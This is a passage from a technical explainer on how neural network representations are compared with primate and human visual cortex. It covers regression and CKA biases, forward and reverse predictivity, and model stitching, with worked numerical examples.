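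Scoring the predictions on held-out inputs removes this advantage, because a chance fit to the training inputs doesn't carry over to new ones. But the score then depends on the number of training inputs. If the source has more independent directions than there are training inputs, the score also depends on how much the source varies along each direction, even without a penalty on the weights. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly in this case, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest norm, which favors the directions along which the source varies most.

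Cross-validation can also push a correlation score below zero. If the responses in a held-out fold are high, the mean of the remaining responses is low. Predictions close to the training mean therefore correlate negatively with the true responses when all folds are pooled. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) found that predicting the training mean gave a correlation of −0.092 in one fMRI dataset.

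Canatar and colleagues used a theory that predicts the held-out error from the source's variances and the target's alignment with the source's patterns. Let t be the number of training inputs, v_i the source's variance along its i-th pattern, and W_i, as before, the share of the target's variance along that pattern. The expected error, as a share of the target's variance, is

$$E(t)=\frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_i W_i\left(\frac{\tilde\lambda}{t v_i+\tilde\lambda}\right)^2,\qquad \tilde\lambda=\lambda+\tilde\lambda\sum_i\frac{v_i}{t v_i+\tilde\lambda},\qquad \phi=\sum_i\frac{t v_i^2}{(t v_i+\tilde\lambda)^2}$$

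The sum includes patterns that the source lacks, for which v_i is 0. The squared factor is the ridge error from the previous section, with an effective penalty λ̃ in place of λ. Overfitting multiplies the error by 1/(1 − φ).

The effective penalty can be positive even when λ is 0. If the source has r directions of equal variance v, and r exceeds the number of training inputs t, the second equation gives λ̃ = v(r − t). The error for a target inside the source's span is then 1 − t/r. With 200 training inputs, a source with 1,000 directions of equal variance has a held-out score of 0.2, even though its span contains the target.

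Uneven variances change this result. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 directions have variance 100 and the other 990 have variance 1. With 200 training inputs, a target along the high-variance directions scores above 0.99, while a target along the low-variance ones scores about 0.15, even though the source contains both equally well.

The ranking of two sources can also depend on how much data the researcher has. Suppose source X has 1,000 equal directions that contain all of the target, and source Y has 100 equal directions that contain 80% of the target's variance.

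| Training inputs | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Canatar and colleagues warn that benchmark rankings may change in this way with the division into training and test images.

They checked the theory on 516 stages of their 32 networks, using a ridge penalty close to zero. The predicted errors accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured errors in V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), and about 90% in V1 and V2. They then used the theory to explain why trained networks predict the brain better than untrained ones, especially in V2, V4 and IT. In a pairing experiment like the earlier one, with a trained and an untrained ResNet50, the trained network's alignments lowered the error in IT with either network's variances. The untrained network's variances fell off much faster, but this wasn't the main reason for its poorer predictions.

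Some networks are trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a classifier. Alignment also explained why the early stages of these networks predicted V1 better than the same stages of ordinary networks. In V2, V4 and IT, the two kinds of network had about the same overall error, but the resistant networks concentrated their errors in fewer patterns. Two networks with similar held-out scores can therefore differ in what they fail to predict.

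### Why the selected penalty differs between studies

Two studies can use the same cross-validation procedure and still give a source direction different weight. Take a single direction with squared singular value a. Suppose that the target's true weight on it is w and that each response contains noise of variance σ². The expected squared error of the ridge weight is

$$\frac{\lambda^2w^2+\sigma^2a}{(a+\lambda)^2}$$

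The first term in the numerator comes from shrinking the true weight and the second from fitting noise. The error is smallest when λ = σ²/w², so the best penalty is larger when responses are noisier.

The number of inputs affects a but not the best λ. Suppose the direction has variance 1 and the best λ is 100. With 100 inputs, a is about 100 and ridge keeps half of the prediction along this direction. With 900 inputs, it keeps nine tenths. If the study with 100 inputs averages four presentations of each input, the noise variance falls to a quarter, the best λ falls to 25, and ridge keeps four fifths.

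When the source has several directions, the same λ applies to all of them, so its best value is a compromise. With few inputs, that value depends mostly on the strong directions. As the number of inputs grows, the strong directions become easy to estimate and the weak ones matter more, so the selected λ changes with sample size.

The criterion for choosing λ also matters. Leutenegger chose λ by squared error, although the reported score was a correlation. In simulations, choosing by correlation often picked the smallest penalty available, because correlation is insensitive to much of the effect of λ.

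### Whether more dimensions raise encoding scores

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) compared 568 convolutional layers, mostly from ResNets trained on different tasks and images. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality on 10,000 photographs, after averaging its activations over image positions. They used partial least squares to predict held-out responses at 168 recording sites in monkey IT.

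Elmoznino and Bonner found that layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better. This held among layers at the same depth, and separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks. They found a similar pattern in human object-selective cortex, weaker ones in several other visual areas, and none in monkey V1. The relationship in IT also appeared with RSA, which doesn't fit a map, so a larger capacity for fitting data can't fully explain it.

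Canatar and colleagues found little correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in their 32 networks, as they had expected, because the error depends on alignment as well as variances. Conwell and colleagues found no correlation among trained networks with widely varying architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture affects the variance spectrum in ways unrelated to learning, so the same dimensionality can mean different things in a ResNet and a transformer. They add that Conwell and colleagues didn't average over image positions, and that the relationship is weaker in their own data without this step.

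These results are compatible if effective dimensionality raises scores mainly when networks are otherwise alike. Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations support this, since dimensionality drove the scores when it varied a lot between networks that were all at least partly aligned with the brain, but not when alignment varied more. They also point out that high-dimensional networks should tend to predict the brain better even if the brain's representation is low-dimensional. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the brain uses as many dimensions as the network.

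The number of dimensions can also be a preprocessing choice. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) predicted the fMRI responses of 66 people from descriptions of movies. Keeping 128 dimensions of the descriptions instead of 64 raised the mean R² substantially, and the predictions became significant across most of the cortex. The extra dimensions also added content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimensionality.

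### A normalization choice that reversed a ranking

Several studies had reported that networks with random weights match V1 at least as well as trained networks do. Leutenegger had reported this too, and traced it to how the analysis normalized the brain data. The new analysis compared a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from five different sets of starting weights, with untrained versions of the same architecture. It used fMRI responses from THINGS (three people, 720 images) and the Natural Scenes Dataset, or NSD (eight people, 515 images).

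Under ridge regression, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets. With the first layer's activations averaged within each region of a 4-by-4 image grid, the untrained network's median correlation was 0.043 lower in THINGS and 0.054 lower in NSD. It was also lower at every other grid size Leutenegger tried.

RSA gave different results. Leutenegger measured the dissimilarity of two images as 1 minus the correlation between their response patterns, then correlated the network's dissimilarities with the brain's. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's, using single presentations of each image. The rows differ only in how the analysis normalized each voxel, the small volume of brain tissue in which fMRI measures responses.

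| Voxel normalization | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The untrained network's advantage comes from a pattern of voxel responses common to all the images. If two images produce opposite patterns in three voxels, (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), their correlation is −1. Adding a common pattern (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), whose correlation is 0.985. The measured dissimilarities then depend mainly on how strongly each image evokes the common pattern.

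Normalizing within a session removes this pattern. Normalizing over all sessions didn't remove it in THINGS, because the 720 images came from one session, whose mean differed from the overall mean. The NSD images were spread over 30 sessions, so the session means largely averaged out.

When the common pattern was left in, overall response strength dominated the dissimilarities in the brain and both networks, but more so in the untrained network than in the trained one. Removing the influence of response strength from both the brain and the networks changed the NSD difference from +0.116 to −0.009. Ridge regression wasn't affected because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the common pattern. Linear CKA also avoids the problem when the researcher centers every column, as its definition requires.

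Leutenegger predicted the reversal in NSD before downloading the unnormalized data, which strengthens the explanation, but 24 of the study's 88 predictions failed. In THINGS, the untrained network also kept an unexplained advantage of 0.023 under Euclidean distance, which a shared pattern does not affect.

The ridge result is only weak evidence that training makes networks resemble V1. Two simple features, luminance and local contrast, predicted V1 better than either network in both datasets. On the 4-by-4 grid in NSD, they reached a correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

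### CKA with few inputs or few neurons

CKA doesn't have the defect in Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, but too few inputs can still inflate it. For two unrelated random matrices with n inputs and p_A and p_B units, its expected value is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_A)(1+n/p_B)}}$$

With 1,000 inputs, the linear CKA between two layers of independent random activations, A and B, is about 0.09 if each layer has 100 units, 0.5 if each has 1,000, and 0.91 if each has 10,000. The diagonals of the matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ inflate the score because they hold each input's similarity to itself, which is large in both matrices even when the representations have nothing in common.

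Debiased CKA corrects for the diagonal entries of the kernel matrices. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that debiased CKA stayed near zero for random data even when units far outnumbered inputs. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a representation raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

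Gröger and colleagues showed that Procrustes similarity has a similar bias, and proposed a correction that works for any index. To apply it, a researcher repeatedly shuffles the rows of B so that they no longer match the inputs in A, and recomputes the score each time. The researcher then takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescales so that a perfect match still scores 1.

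Researchers often report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deep networks because more layers give more chances for a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search on each shuffle and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. This is one of the two corrections behind their result on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, described earlier.

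Recording few neurons biases CKA in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{D_A-1}{p_A}\right)\left(1+\frac{D_B-1}{p_B}\right)}}$$

where the numerator is the true value for the full populations, D_A and D_B are their effective dimensionalities, and p_A and p_B are the numbers of recorded neurons. If two identical populations have an effective dimensionality of 100 and the experimenter records 50 neurons from each, the expected score is 0.34 instead of 1.

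Debiased CKA correctly gives 0 for random matrices, because a true value of 0 stays 0 when multiplied by any factor. Chun and colleagues argue that the 2024 paper wrongly took this to mean that debiasing also removes the effect of recording few neurons. Their own correction also excludes terms that pair a neuron with itself.

A test of the corrected CKA used recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two monkeys. For two groups of electrodes from the same area of the same monkey, the true CKA should have been close to 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both much lower, while the corrected value was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the corrected values were about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

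Late layers of artificial networks matched IT less well than early layers matched V1, but the two monkeys also differed more from each other in IT. Relative to how much the monkeys differed in each area, the networks matched all three areas about equally well. The weaker match to IT therefore doesn't necessarily mean that networks are poorer models of it.

Kang and colleagues explain that with few neurons, the principal patterns in the sample become mixtures of the population's patterns, and a pattern whose variance is too low can't be recovered at all. This lowers both CCA and CKA scores. Their correction relies on the power-law variances mentioned earlier and reliably recovers only the strongest patterns.

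### Features that share units

Two networks that encode the same features can still have low scores, even with unlimited inputs and every unit recorded. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature a direction across many units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analyzed two networks that encode the same K features in m units each, using independent random directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the expected CKA is approximately m/(m + K), which is close to m/K when m is much smaller than K.

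Regression has the same weakness, but its score depends on the width of the source. A source with m_A units spans m_A of the K feature dimensions, so on average it recovers a share m_A/K of any target that encodes the features at random. Suppose there are 1,000 features, A has 500 units and B has 100. Then R²(A→B) is about 0.5, R²(B→A) is about 0.1 and CKA is about 0.17, even though both networks encode all 1,000 features.

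Low scores needn't mean that information is missing, because a nonlinear decoder can often recover all the features if only a few are active for each input. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks sharing only some of their features could have a higher CKA than two networks sharing all of them, if the second pair squeezed its features into fewer units.

Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations could avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues recovered features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In simulations, autoencoders trained with access to the true features raised R² to nearly 1 if the networks had enough units for the features to be recoverable. Autoencoders trained on the activations alone restored much of the lost R².

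The evidence from real networks is weaker. For most of the layers that Liu and colleagues compared in DINO and CLIP vision models, one network's autoencoder features predicted the other network better than the raw activations did. But they trained each autoencoder partly to reconstruct one network's activations from the other's, and gave it twice as many features as the layer had units. Either choice could raise the prediction score even without superposition.

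Superposition, as well as chance agreement, may help explain why larger networks often look more alike. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger networks compress their features less, so CKA underestimates their similarity less. Shuffling the inputs corrects for chance agreement but not for this underestimate.

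## Forward and reverse prediction between models and brains

Most comparisons between neural networks and brains score prediction in only one direction. If A holds a model's activations and B holds recorded neural responses to the same images, R²(A→B) is the model's forward predictivity, or how well its units predict the neurons. Reverse predictivity, R²(B→A), is how well the neurons predict the units. Researchers usually score each neuron or unit separately on held-out images and take the mean or median, so a unit that varies little counts as much as one that varies a lot.

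Recent studies have found that reverse scores are much lower than forward scores. The low scores could mean that models represent things the brain doesn't, but they could also arise because experimenters record only a small sample of neurons.

### Why most studies predict in one direction

Neuroscientists build models to explain neurons, so they ask how well a model predicts their responses. Reverse prediction, from brain to model, is also harder to do well. Researchers can measure every unit in a model but often only a few neurons in a brain, as Kazemian (2025) points out in the Stanford lecture *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*. Brain-Score made forward prediction a public standard. It scores a model's predictions separately for each of four visual areas and adds a score for behavior, as *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* explains.

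R²(A→B) doesn't measure what A has and B lacks, so adding units to a model never lowers its forward score in an exact fit, even if nothing in the brain resembles those units.

Forward scores also no longer separate the leading models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that hundreds of models predict visual neurons equally well. Differences between the models appeared when researchers used them to design images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates. *Only Brains Align with Brains* notes that recent work has found that benchmark rankings do not discriminate well between models and are not robust.

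Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the similarity between animals as the standard for judging a model. The researcher computes a distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, then compares the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test detects no difference and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. On common benchmarks for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), forward predictivity is already about 90% of the level between animals. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models fall far short of that level.

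*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes networks' fit to IT less favorably. It reports that they explain only about half of the variance of IT neurons and that their scores have hardly changed in ten years. Both descriptions can be correct if monkeys also predict one another imperfectly.

However, a model may match the score between animals partly because it has more predictors. A model has thousands of units, while an animal has at most a few hundred recording sites, and a source with few directions can explain only a limited part of the target's responses. The statistical test can also make the comparison easier to pass, since with only a few animals it may fail to detect a real difference.

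### The asymmetry in monkey inferior temporal cortex

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) measured how well neural responses in macaque IT predict the responses of units in artificial networks. Even models with high forward predictivity, which explained around 50% of the neurons' variance, often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. Prediction scores between the two monkeys were symmetric. Muzellec and Kar concluded that the asymmetry between models and monkeys is a real mismatch, and that the unpredictable units reflect "biologically inaccessible dimensions".

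They call units common if IT predicts them well and unique if it predicts them poorly. Unlike the unique units, the common units were relevant to behavior and generalized across species.

*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference abstract from the same project, describes a similar comparison in more detail. The recordings came from 288 sites in two macaques, which performed 45 tasks that each required telling two objects apart. The study used 1,320 images and included data from 80 people. Muzellec and Kar compared the 10% of each network's units with the highest explained variance to the 10% with the lowest. CKA was higher for the top 10% than for the full set of units, and lower for the bottom 10%. The top units were also more accurate than the bottom units at predicting which images humans and macaques found easy or hard. The asymmetry appeared in a vision transformer,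 ResNet50v2, Inception-v3 and AlexNet.

The higher CKA is largely expected, because the selection already favored units that resemble the neurons. The link to behavior is more informative, but it has a simple explanation. A unit whose response depends on which object is in the image is easier to predict from any source that also carries object information, and it is more useful for predicting object recognition. In the monkeys too, the neurons that were best predicted from the other monkey's neurons were also better at predicting human behavior.

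The talk abstract *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that increasing a model's capacity or optimizing it for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. It also reports that networks trained on several behaviorally meaningful objectives can improve in both directions. The effect of capacity is unsurprising, because a larger model gives forward prediction more dimensions to use and reverse prediction more dimensions to account for.

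Mineault interprets the asymmetry as evidence that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. Artificial networks may be freer than brains to pick up brittle features that work on their training images but don't generalize. Mineault supports this with Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks trained to resist adversarial images have higher reverse scores.

This interpretation seems to conflict with earlier evidence that brains and networks share a small set of universal dimensions. Mineault suggests that both are right, because the method behind that evidence gives most weight to high-variance directions, so many weak ones barely affect its result. They would have little effect on CKA too. Suppose a model has one direction with variance 20 that the brain shares, and 80 other directions with variance 1 that the brain lacks. CKA is then 20/√480, or 0.91, while R²(B→A) is 20/100, or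 0.20.

### Whether the asymmetry shows a mismatch

As the superposition example showed, the scores in the two directions can differ widely even when both systems encode the same features. To apply this to neural recordings, suppose two monkeys and a model all encode the same 1,000 features with equal strength. Every model unit and every neuron responds to its own random mix of the features. The experimenter measures all 1,000 model units but records from only 150 sites in each monkey. With unlimited images and no noise, the expected scores are:

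| Source | Target | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all 1,000 units | Either monkey | 1 |
| Either monkey | Model | 0.15 |
| Either monkey | The other monkey | 0.15 |
| Model, 150 random units | Either monkey | 0.15 |

The scores here are symmetric between the monkeys but not between model and monkey, because 150 sites can span at most 150 of the 1,000 directions. Muzellec and Kar took the same pattern as confirmation of a mismatch.

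The symmetry between monkeys rules out some problems. If the regression favored one direction, or one monkey's recordings were much poorer, the two scores would probably differ. But the two monkeys have similar numbers of sites and similar noise, so comparing them doesn't reproduce the imbalance between a fully measured model and a partly measured brain.

The size of the scores is more informative than their symmetry. In the example, a monkey predicts the model exactly as well as the other monkey. If real recordings predict another monkey's neurons much better than a model's units, a shortage of recording sites can't be the only reason, because the same sites make both predictions. The model's units must then vary along directions that the sites capture less well than those along which the other monkey's neurons vary. The brain could still contain the model's directions at low variance, so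 the gap wouldn't show whether the model and brain contain different directions or weight the same ones differently.

Matching the number of units is another useful control, but it has to be done in the forward direction. If we choose 150 of the model's units at random as targets, the average reverse score stays at 0.15, because the sites predict each unit as poorly as before. If we instead use those 150 units to predict the sites, the forward score falls from 1 to 0.15 and the asymmetry disappears. An asymmetry that remained after this matching would be much stronger evidence of a mismatch.

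#### Noise in the source

Neural noise affects the two directions differently. In the forward direction, the noise is in the responses being predicted, so it limits the score, and repeated presentations of the same stimuli can measure that limit. If only 70% of a neuron's variance is repeatable, a perfect model has an R² of 0.7, and dividing by 0.7 corrects the score to 1.

In the reverse direction, the noise is in the source, where it both adds error to the predictions and changes the regression weights. Feather and colleagues recommend dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of two consistencies: how well the target's responses agree across repeats, and how well predictions agree between maps fitted to separate halves of the data.

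This correction helps but may not be complete. Suppose a model unit is the sum of two uncorrelated patterns of equal variance. One site carries the first pattern without noise, and another carries the second with as much noise as signal. Regressing the unit on both sites halves the weight on the noisy one, so R² is 0.75. Predictions from independent repeats correlate at 0.83, and dividing R² by this correlation gives 0.90. The score stays below 1 because the predictions underweight the second pattern even after the noise is averaged out. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* describes correcting for noise in the source as a major open challenge.

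Even a noise-free reverse score would test only linear prediction from the recorded sites. A unit may be unpredictable because the relevant neurons lie elsewhere in IT, or because it depends nonlinearly on the recorded responses. The regression therefore cannot show that the unit's dimension is "biologically inaccessible".

### Steering a network's variance spectrum

If the asymmetry depends on how many directions a model uses, changing the model's variance spectrum should change the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tested this with SimCLR in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. SimCLR trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images.

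They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, holding out a fifth of them for validation. In one late layer, they assumed that the variance of the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i^α, and estimated α from directions 5 to 15 in each batch. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{SimCLR}}+\gamma\,\lvert\alpha-\hat\alpha\rvert$$

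Here $\hat\alpha$ is the target exponent and γ is the strength of the penalty. A larger α means a steeper spectrum, with more of the variance in a few directions. Training did not use the neural data.

For evaluation, they used a set of recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT, with responses to 3,200 images averaged over 50 presentations. They kept only sites whose responses agreed well between halves of the presentations, so noise is probably a smaller problem here than the number of sites. Ridge regression with five-part cross-validation gave the forward score F and the reverse score R, both as squared correlations corrected for reliability. To combine them, Kostousov and colleagues used a composite that Muzellec and Kar had introduced, the harmonic mean:

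$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

The harmonic mean penalizes asymmetry between the two directions. Scores of 30% and 30% give 30%, while 50% and 10% give about 17%. When one score is much lower than the other, the harmonic mean is close to twice the lower score, so it depends mostly on the weaker direction.

With the strongest penalty (γ = 3) and the steepest spectra, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29% and the composite rose from about 20% to 31%. Steeper spectra also had lower effective dimensionality.

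#### The cost in forward prediction

Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss of forward predictivity as "modest", but their other figures imply a large one. Solving the formula for the forward score gives F = HR/(2R − H), where H is the composite:

| | Reverse | Composite | Implied forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SimCLR | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Steepest spectra | 29% | 31% | 33% |

On these figures, forward predictivity fell by almost half, and the ordinary average of the two directions fell from 36% to 31%. The starting forward score of 60% is very sensitive to rounding. If 12% and 20% are each correct to the nearest whole number, it could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. The final forward score is much less uncertain, at 32% to 35%. The smallest fall consistent with the rounded figures is therefore about nine percentage points, or a fifth of the starting score. These calculations also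 assume that the composite comes from the same averages as the two separate scores, which may not be exactly true if each is a median over several models.

The composite score therefore improved only because reverse prediction improved. Whether this makes the model more like the brain depends on why it did.

#### An easier target

Given the upper limit on R² derived earlier, a small set of predictors can explain more of a network's variance when the network has a steep spectrum. If the variances follow 1/i^α across all the directions that 3,200 centered images allow, 168 noiseless sites could explain at most 22% of the variance when α is 0.5, 66% when α is 1 and 95% when α is 1.5. The real layer won't follow this rule exactly, since the penalty acted only on the slope over directions 5 to 15. A steeper spectrum would still raise the limit even if the sites had nothing to do with vision, but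 actual scores would rise only if the sites captured the strongest directions.

Another result fits this explanation. The composite kept rising as the spectrum became steeper, even past the exponent of about 1 that earlier work reported for visual cortex. If networks became more predictable by matching the brain's spectrum, we might expect the composite to peak near 1. Kostousov and colleagues conclude that matching the exponent isn't enough to maximize alignment.

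A direct test would use 168 units from an unrelated network as the source. If they also predicted the steered models much better than the standard one, the improvement would be weak evidence about the brain.

Kostousov and colleagues also analyzed the fifth of units with the highest reverse scores separately. With the steepest spectra, neurons predicted these common units at 45%, and the units predicted the neurons at 37%. At intermediate exponents, the two directions were about equal. The least predictable fifth improved too, but much less. The near-equality among common units is hard to interpret because selecting units by their reverse score raises that score without constraining the forward score.

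Among models with similar exponents, those trained with a stronger penalty had lower forward scores, so the penalty affected what the network learned in some way besides changing the exponent. The experiment covers only one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings. Still, it shows that a researcher can change the asymmetry considerably by changing the spectrum, without using any neural data.

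### Maps that align real animals with one another

Reverse prediction requires choosing which maps to allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* uses the inter-animal transform class, which it defines as the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses to another's, within the same brain area, as accurately as possible. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, the class of unit reorderings is stricter than the class of linear maps.

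The researcher then uses the same class of maps between the model and the animals, in both directions. A good model should predict the animals, and be predicted by them, about as well as another animal would. Both directions matter because any animal in the population can serve as source or target, so the model has to do both as well. This argument doesn't require similarity to be a distance. The two scores need not be equal, and Kazemian notes that the map from one brain to another isn't symmetric either.

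Finding the exact class would require far more data than anyone has, so the study compared several familiar candidates. Each had to predict responses in the same area of another animal and distinguish that area from other areas.

#### The zippering effect

The first test used simulated animals, copies of an AlexNet model of mouse vision that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training images. The researchers replaced the model's activation function with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the rectified linear unit, and added noise like that of real neurons.

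Ridge regression between copies worked only moderately well in the intermediate layers, but the same layers were close to linearly related before the activation function. The activation function pushed the copies apart, and the next layer's weights brought them back together. The researchers call this alternation the zippering effect.

For example, suppose a unit in one network receives the input x and a unit in another receives −x, where x is equally likely to be −4, 0 or 4. Before the activation function is applied, each unit's input predicts the other's perfectly. Afterward, the first unit outputs about 0.02, 0.69 and 4.02, and the second outputs the same values in reverse order. A linear fit between these outputs explains only 55% of the variance.

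The zippering transform avoids this loss in three steps:

1. It inverts the activation function to recover the source's inputs.
2. It applies a fitted linear map.
3. It applies the activation function again to predict the target's outputs.

In the example, the map multiplies by −1 and the prediction is perfect. The activation function of real neurons is unknown, so an approximate version rescales the source's responses to make their distribution closer to normal and uses an exponential in the third step.

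Among the simulated animals, the exact transform predicted substantially better than ridge regression, and the approximate version fell in between. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did little better than the exact transform, so a more flexible map would probably not predict much better.

#### Soft matching

Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced in 2023, pairs units with similar responses but lets a unit divide its weight among several partners when the populations differ in size. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between source unit i and target unit j, it chooses non-negative weights $T_{ij}$ that maximize

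$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Every source unit has the same total weight, and so does every target unit. When the populations are the same size, the best solution is a one-to-one matching. To compare the method with regression, the researchers predicted each target unit by averaging its partners' predictions in proportion to their weights.

#### Predictivity and specificity

Researchers had often assumed that strict maps are better at telling mechanisms apart and flexible maps better at predicting. To test this, the study measured specificity with a silhouette score. For each layer or brain area in each animal, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

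$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value of s near 1 means that the same area looks alike across animals and different areas look different. If a strict map gives similarities of 0.3 within an area and 0.1 between areas, the dissimilarities are 0.7 and 0.9, and s is 0.22. A more flexible map with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 has an s of 0.67. With an even more flexible map, the similarities might be 0.85 and 0.7, and s falls to 0.5. A map can thus have low specificity because it gives low similarity for the same area in different animals or because it gives high similarity for different areas.

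The results followed this pattern in three populations:

| Population | Predicting the same area | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated animals | Exact zippering, then ridge, then soft matching | Exact zippering above ridge, soft matching and RSA |
| 31 mice, 118 images | Approximate zippering, then ridge, then soft matching | Ridge and zippering above soft matching |
| People, 1,000 images (fMRI) | Ridge about equal to zippering, both above soft matching | Ridge best, soft matching worst |

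The seven-layer network had lower specificity than exact zippering in the simulated animals because it also made different layers look alike. In people, accounting for the activation function did not clearly help, perhaps because each fMRI measurement combines the activity of many neurons.

The mouse data include only about 50 neurons per mouse and area, according to *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, an earlier short paper by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024). The researchers therefore pooled the other 30 mice to predict each one, which gave them about 1,500 source neurons, but they still had only 118 images. With so few images, a flexible map can score worse than it would with more data, so the class of maps that scores best in this test may be stricter than the true best class.

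#### Using both directions to compare models

The direction of prediction changed which method separated the networks best. The study compared five layers from each of four networks with the mouse recordings. Stricter methods, such as soft matching, found larger differences between networks when predicting mouse responses from network responses, while more flexible methods found larger differences in the reverse direction. When the two directions were averaged, the methods separated the networks about equally well. Thobani and colleagues suggest that some networks contain patterns the mouse data lack, which a flexible map can ignore when predicting the mouse but has to account for when predicting the network.

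A larger test used topographic networks, which are trained with a spatial constraint meant to reproduce the layout of visual cortex. Earlier work had distinguished them from ordinary networks with one-to-one matching but not with linear regression from model to brain. With human fMRI data, ridge regression from brain to model separated them clearly and gave the highest scores to networks with an intermediate spatial constraint. Averaged over both directions, ridge regression separated the models much more than soft matching did. The same was true for a set of convolutional networks and transformers that earlier work had separated only by soft matching.

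This agrees with independent evidence that the same topographic networks best reproduce the layout of visual cortex. But the SimCLR experiment suggests that large differences between models in reverse prediction can also come from their spectra. If the spatial constraint makes neighboring units respond alike, it may leave fewer independent directions to predict, and the network would score higher with any narrow source. The researchers plan to study how recording only some of the neurons affects brain-to-model prediction. Predicting each network from a small sample of another network's units would help show whether a higher score reflects a closer match to the brain or a simpler target.

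## Model stitching as a one-directional test

A regression score weights each direction of the target by its variance, even if the network that produced the target does not use that direction. Model stitching tests whether a network can still do its task when activations from another network replace its own. The experimenter cuts two trained networks, joins the front of one to the back of the other with a small trained map, and measures the hybrid's performance.

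### How a stitched network works

The network that supplies the activations is the sender, and the network that takes them in is the receiver. They correspond to the source and the target of a regression. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run each input through the sender up to layer i, which gives the activations A.
2. Pass A through the stitching layer.
3. Feed the result into the receiver in place of its own layer-j activations, B, and run the receiver's remaining layers.

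The experimenter trains only the stitching layer and keeps both networks' weights fixed. Let W be the stitching layer's weights and h the receiver's remaining layers. The receiver alone then outputs h(B), and the stitched network outputs h(AW). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result by the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty}=L(h(AW))-L(h(B))$$

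Here L is the error on test inputs. A penalty of zero or less means the receiver performs at least as well with the sender's activations as with its own. Other papers report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's.

In convolutional networks, the stitching layer is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small linear map at every position in the image. A layer with 64 channels at 32×32 positions has 65,536 units. An unrestricted linear map between two such layers would have over four billion weights, but a 1×1 convolution has only 4,096. It also can't undo a shuffling of the positions, although such a shuffling would leave CKA unchanged.

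If we reverse the roles in case (b) from the earlier examples, the sender's activations are A = [u₁] (the animal alone) and the receiver's are B = [u₁, 3u₂] (the animal and the setting). When the receiver's later layers use only the first unit to distinguish cats from dogs, the stitching layer can copy u₁ into that unit and put anything in the second. The stitched network is then always right, although R²(A→B) is only 0.1 and CKA is 0.11.

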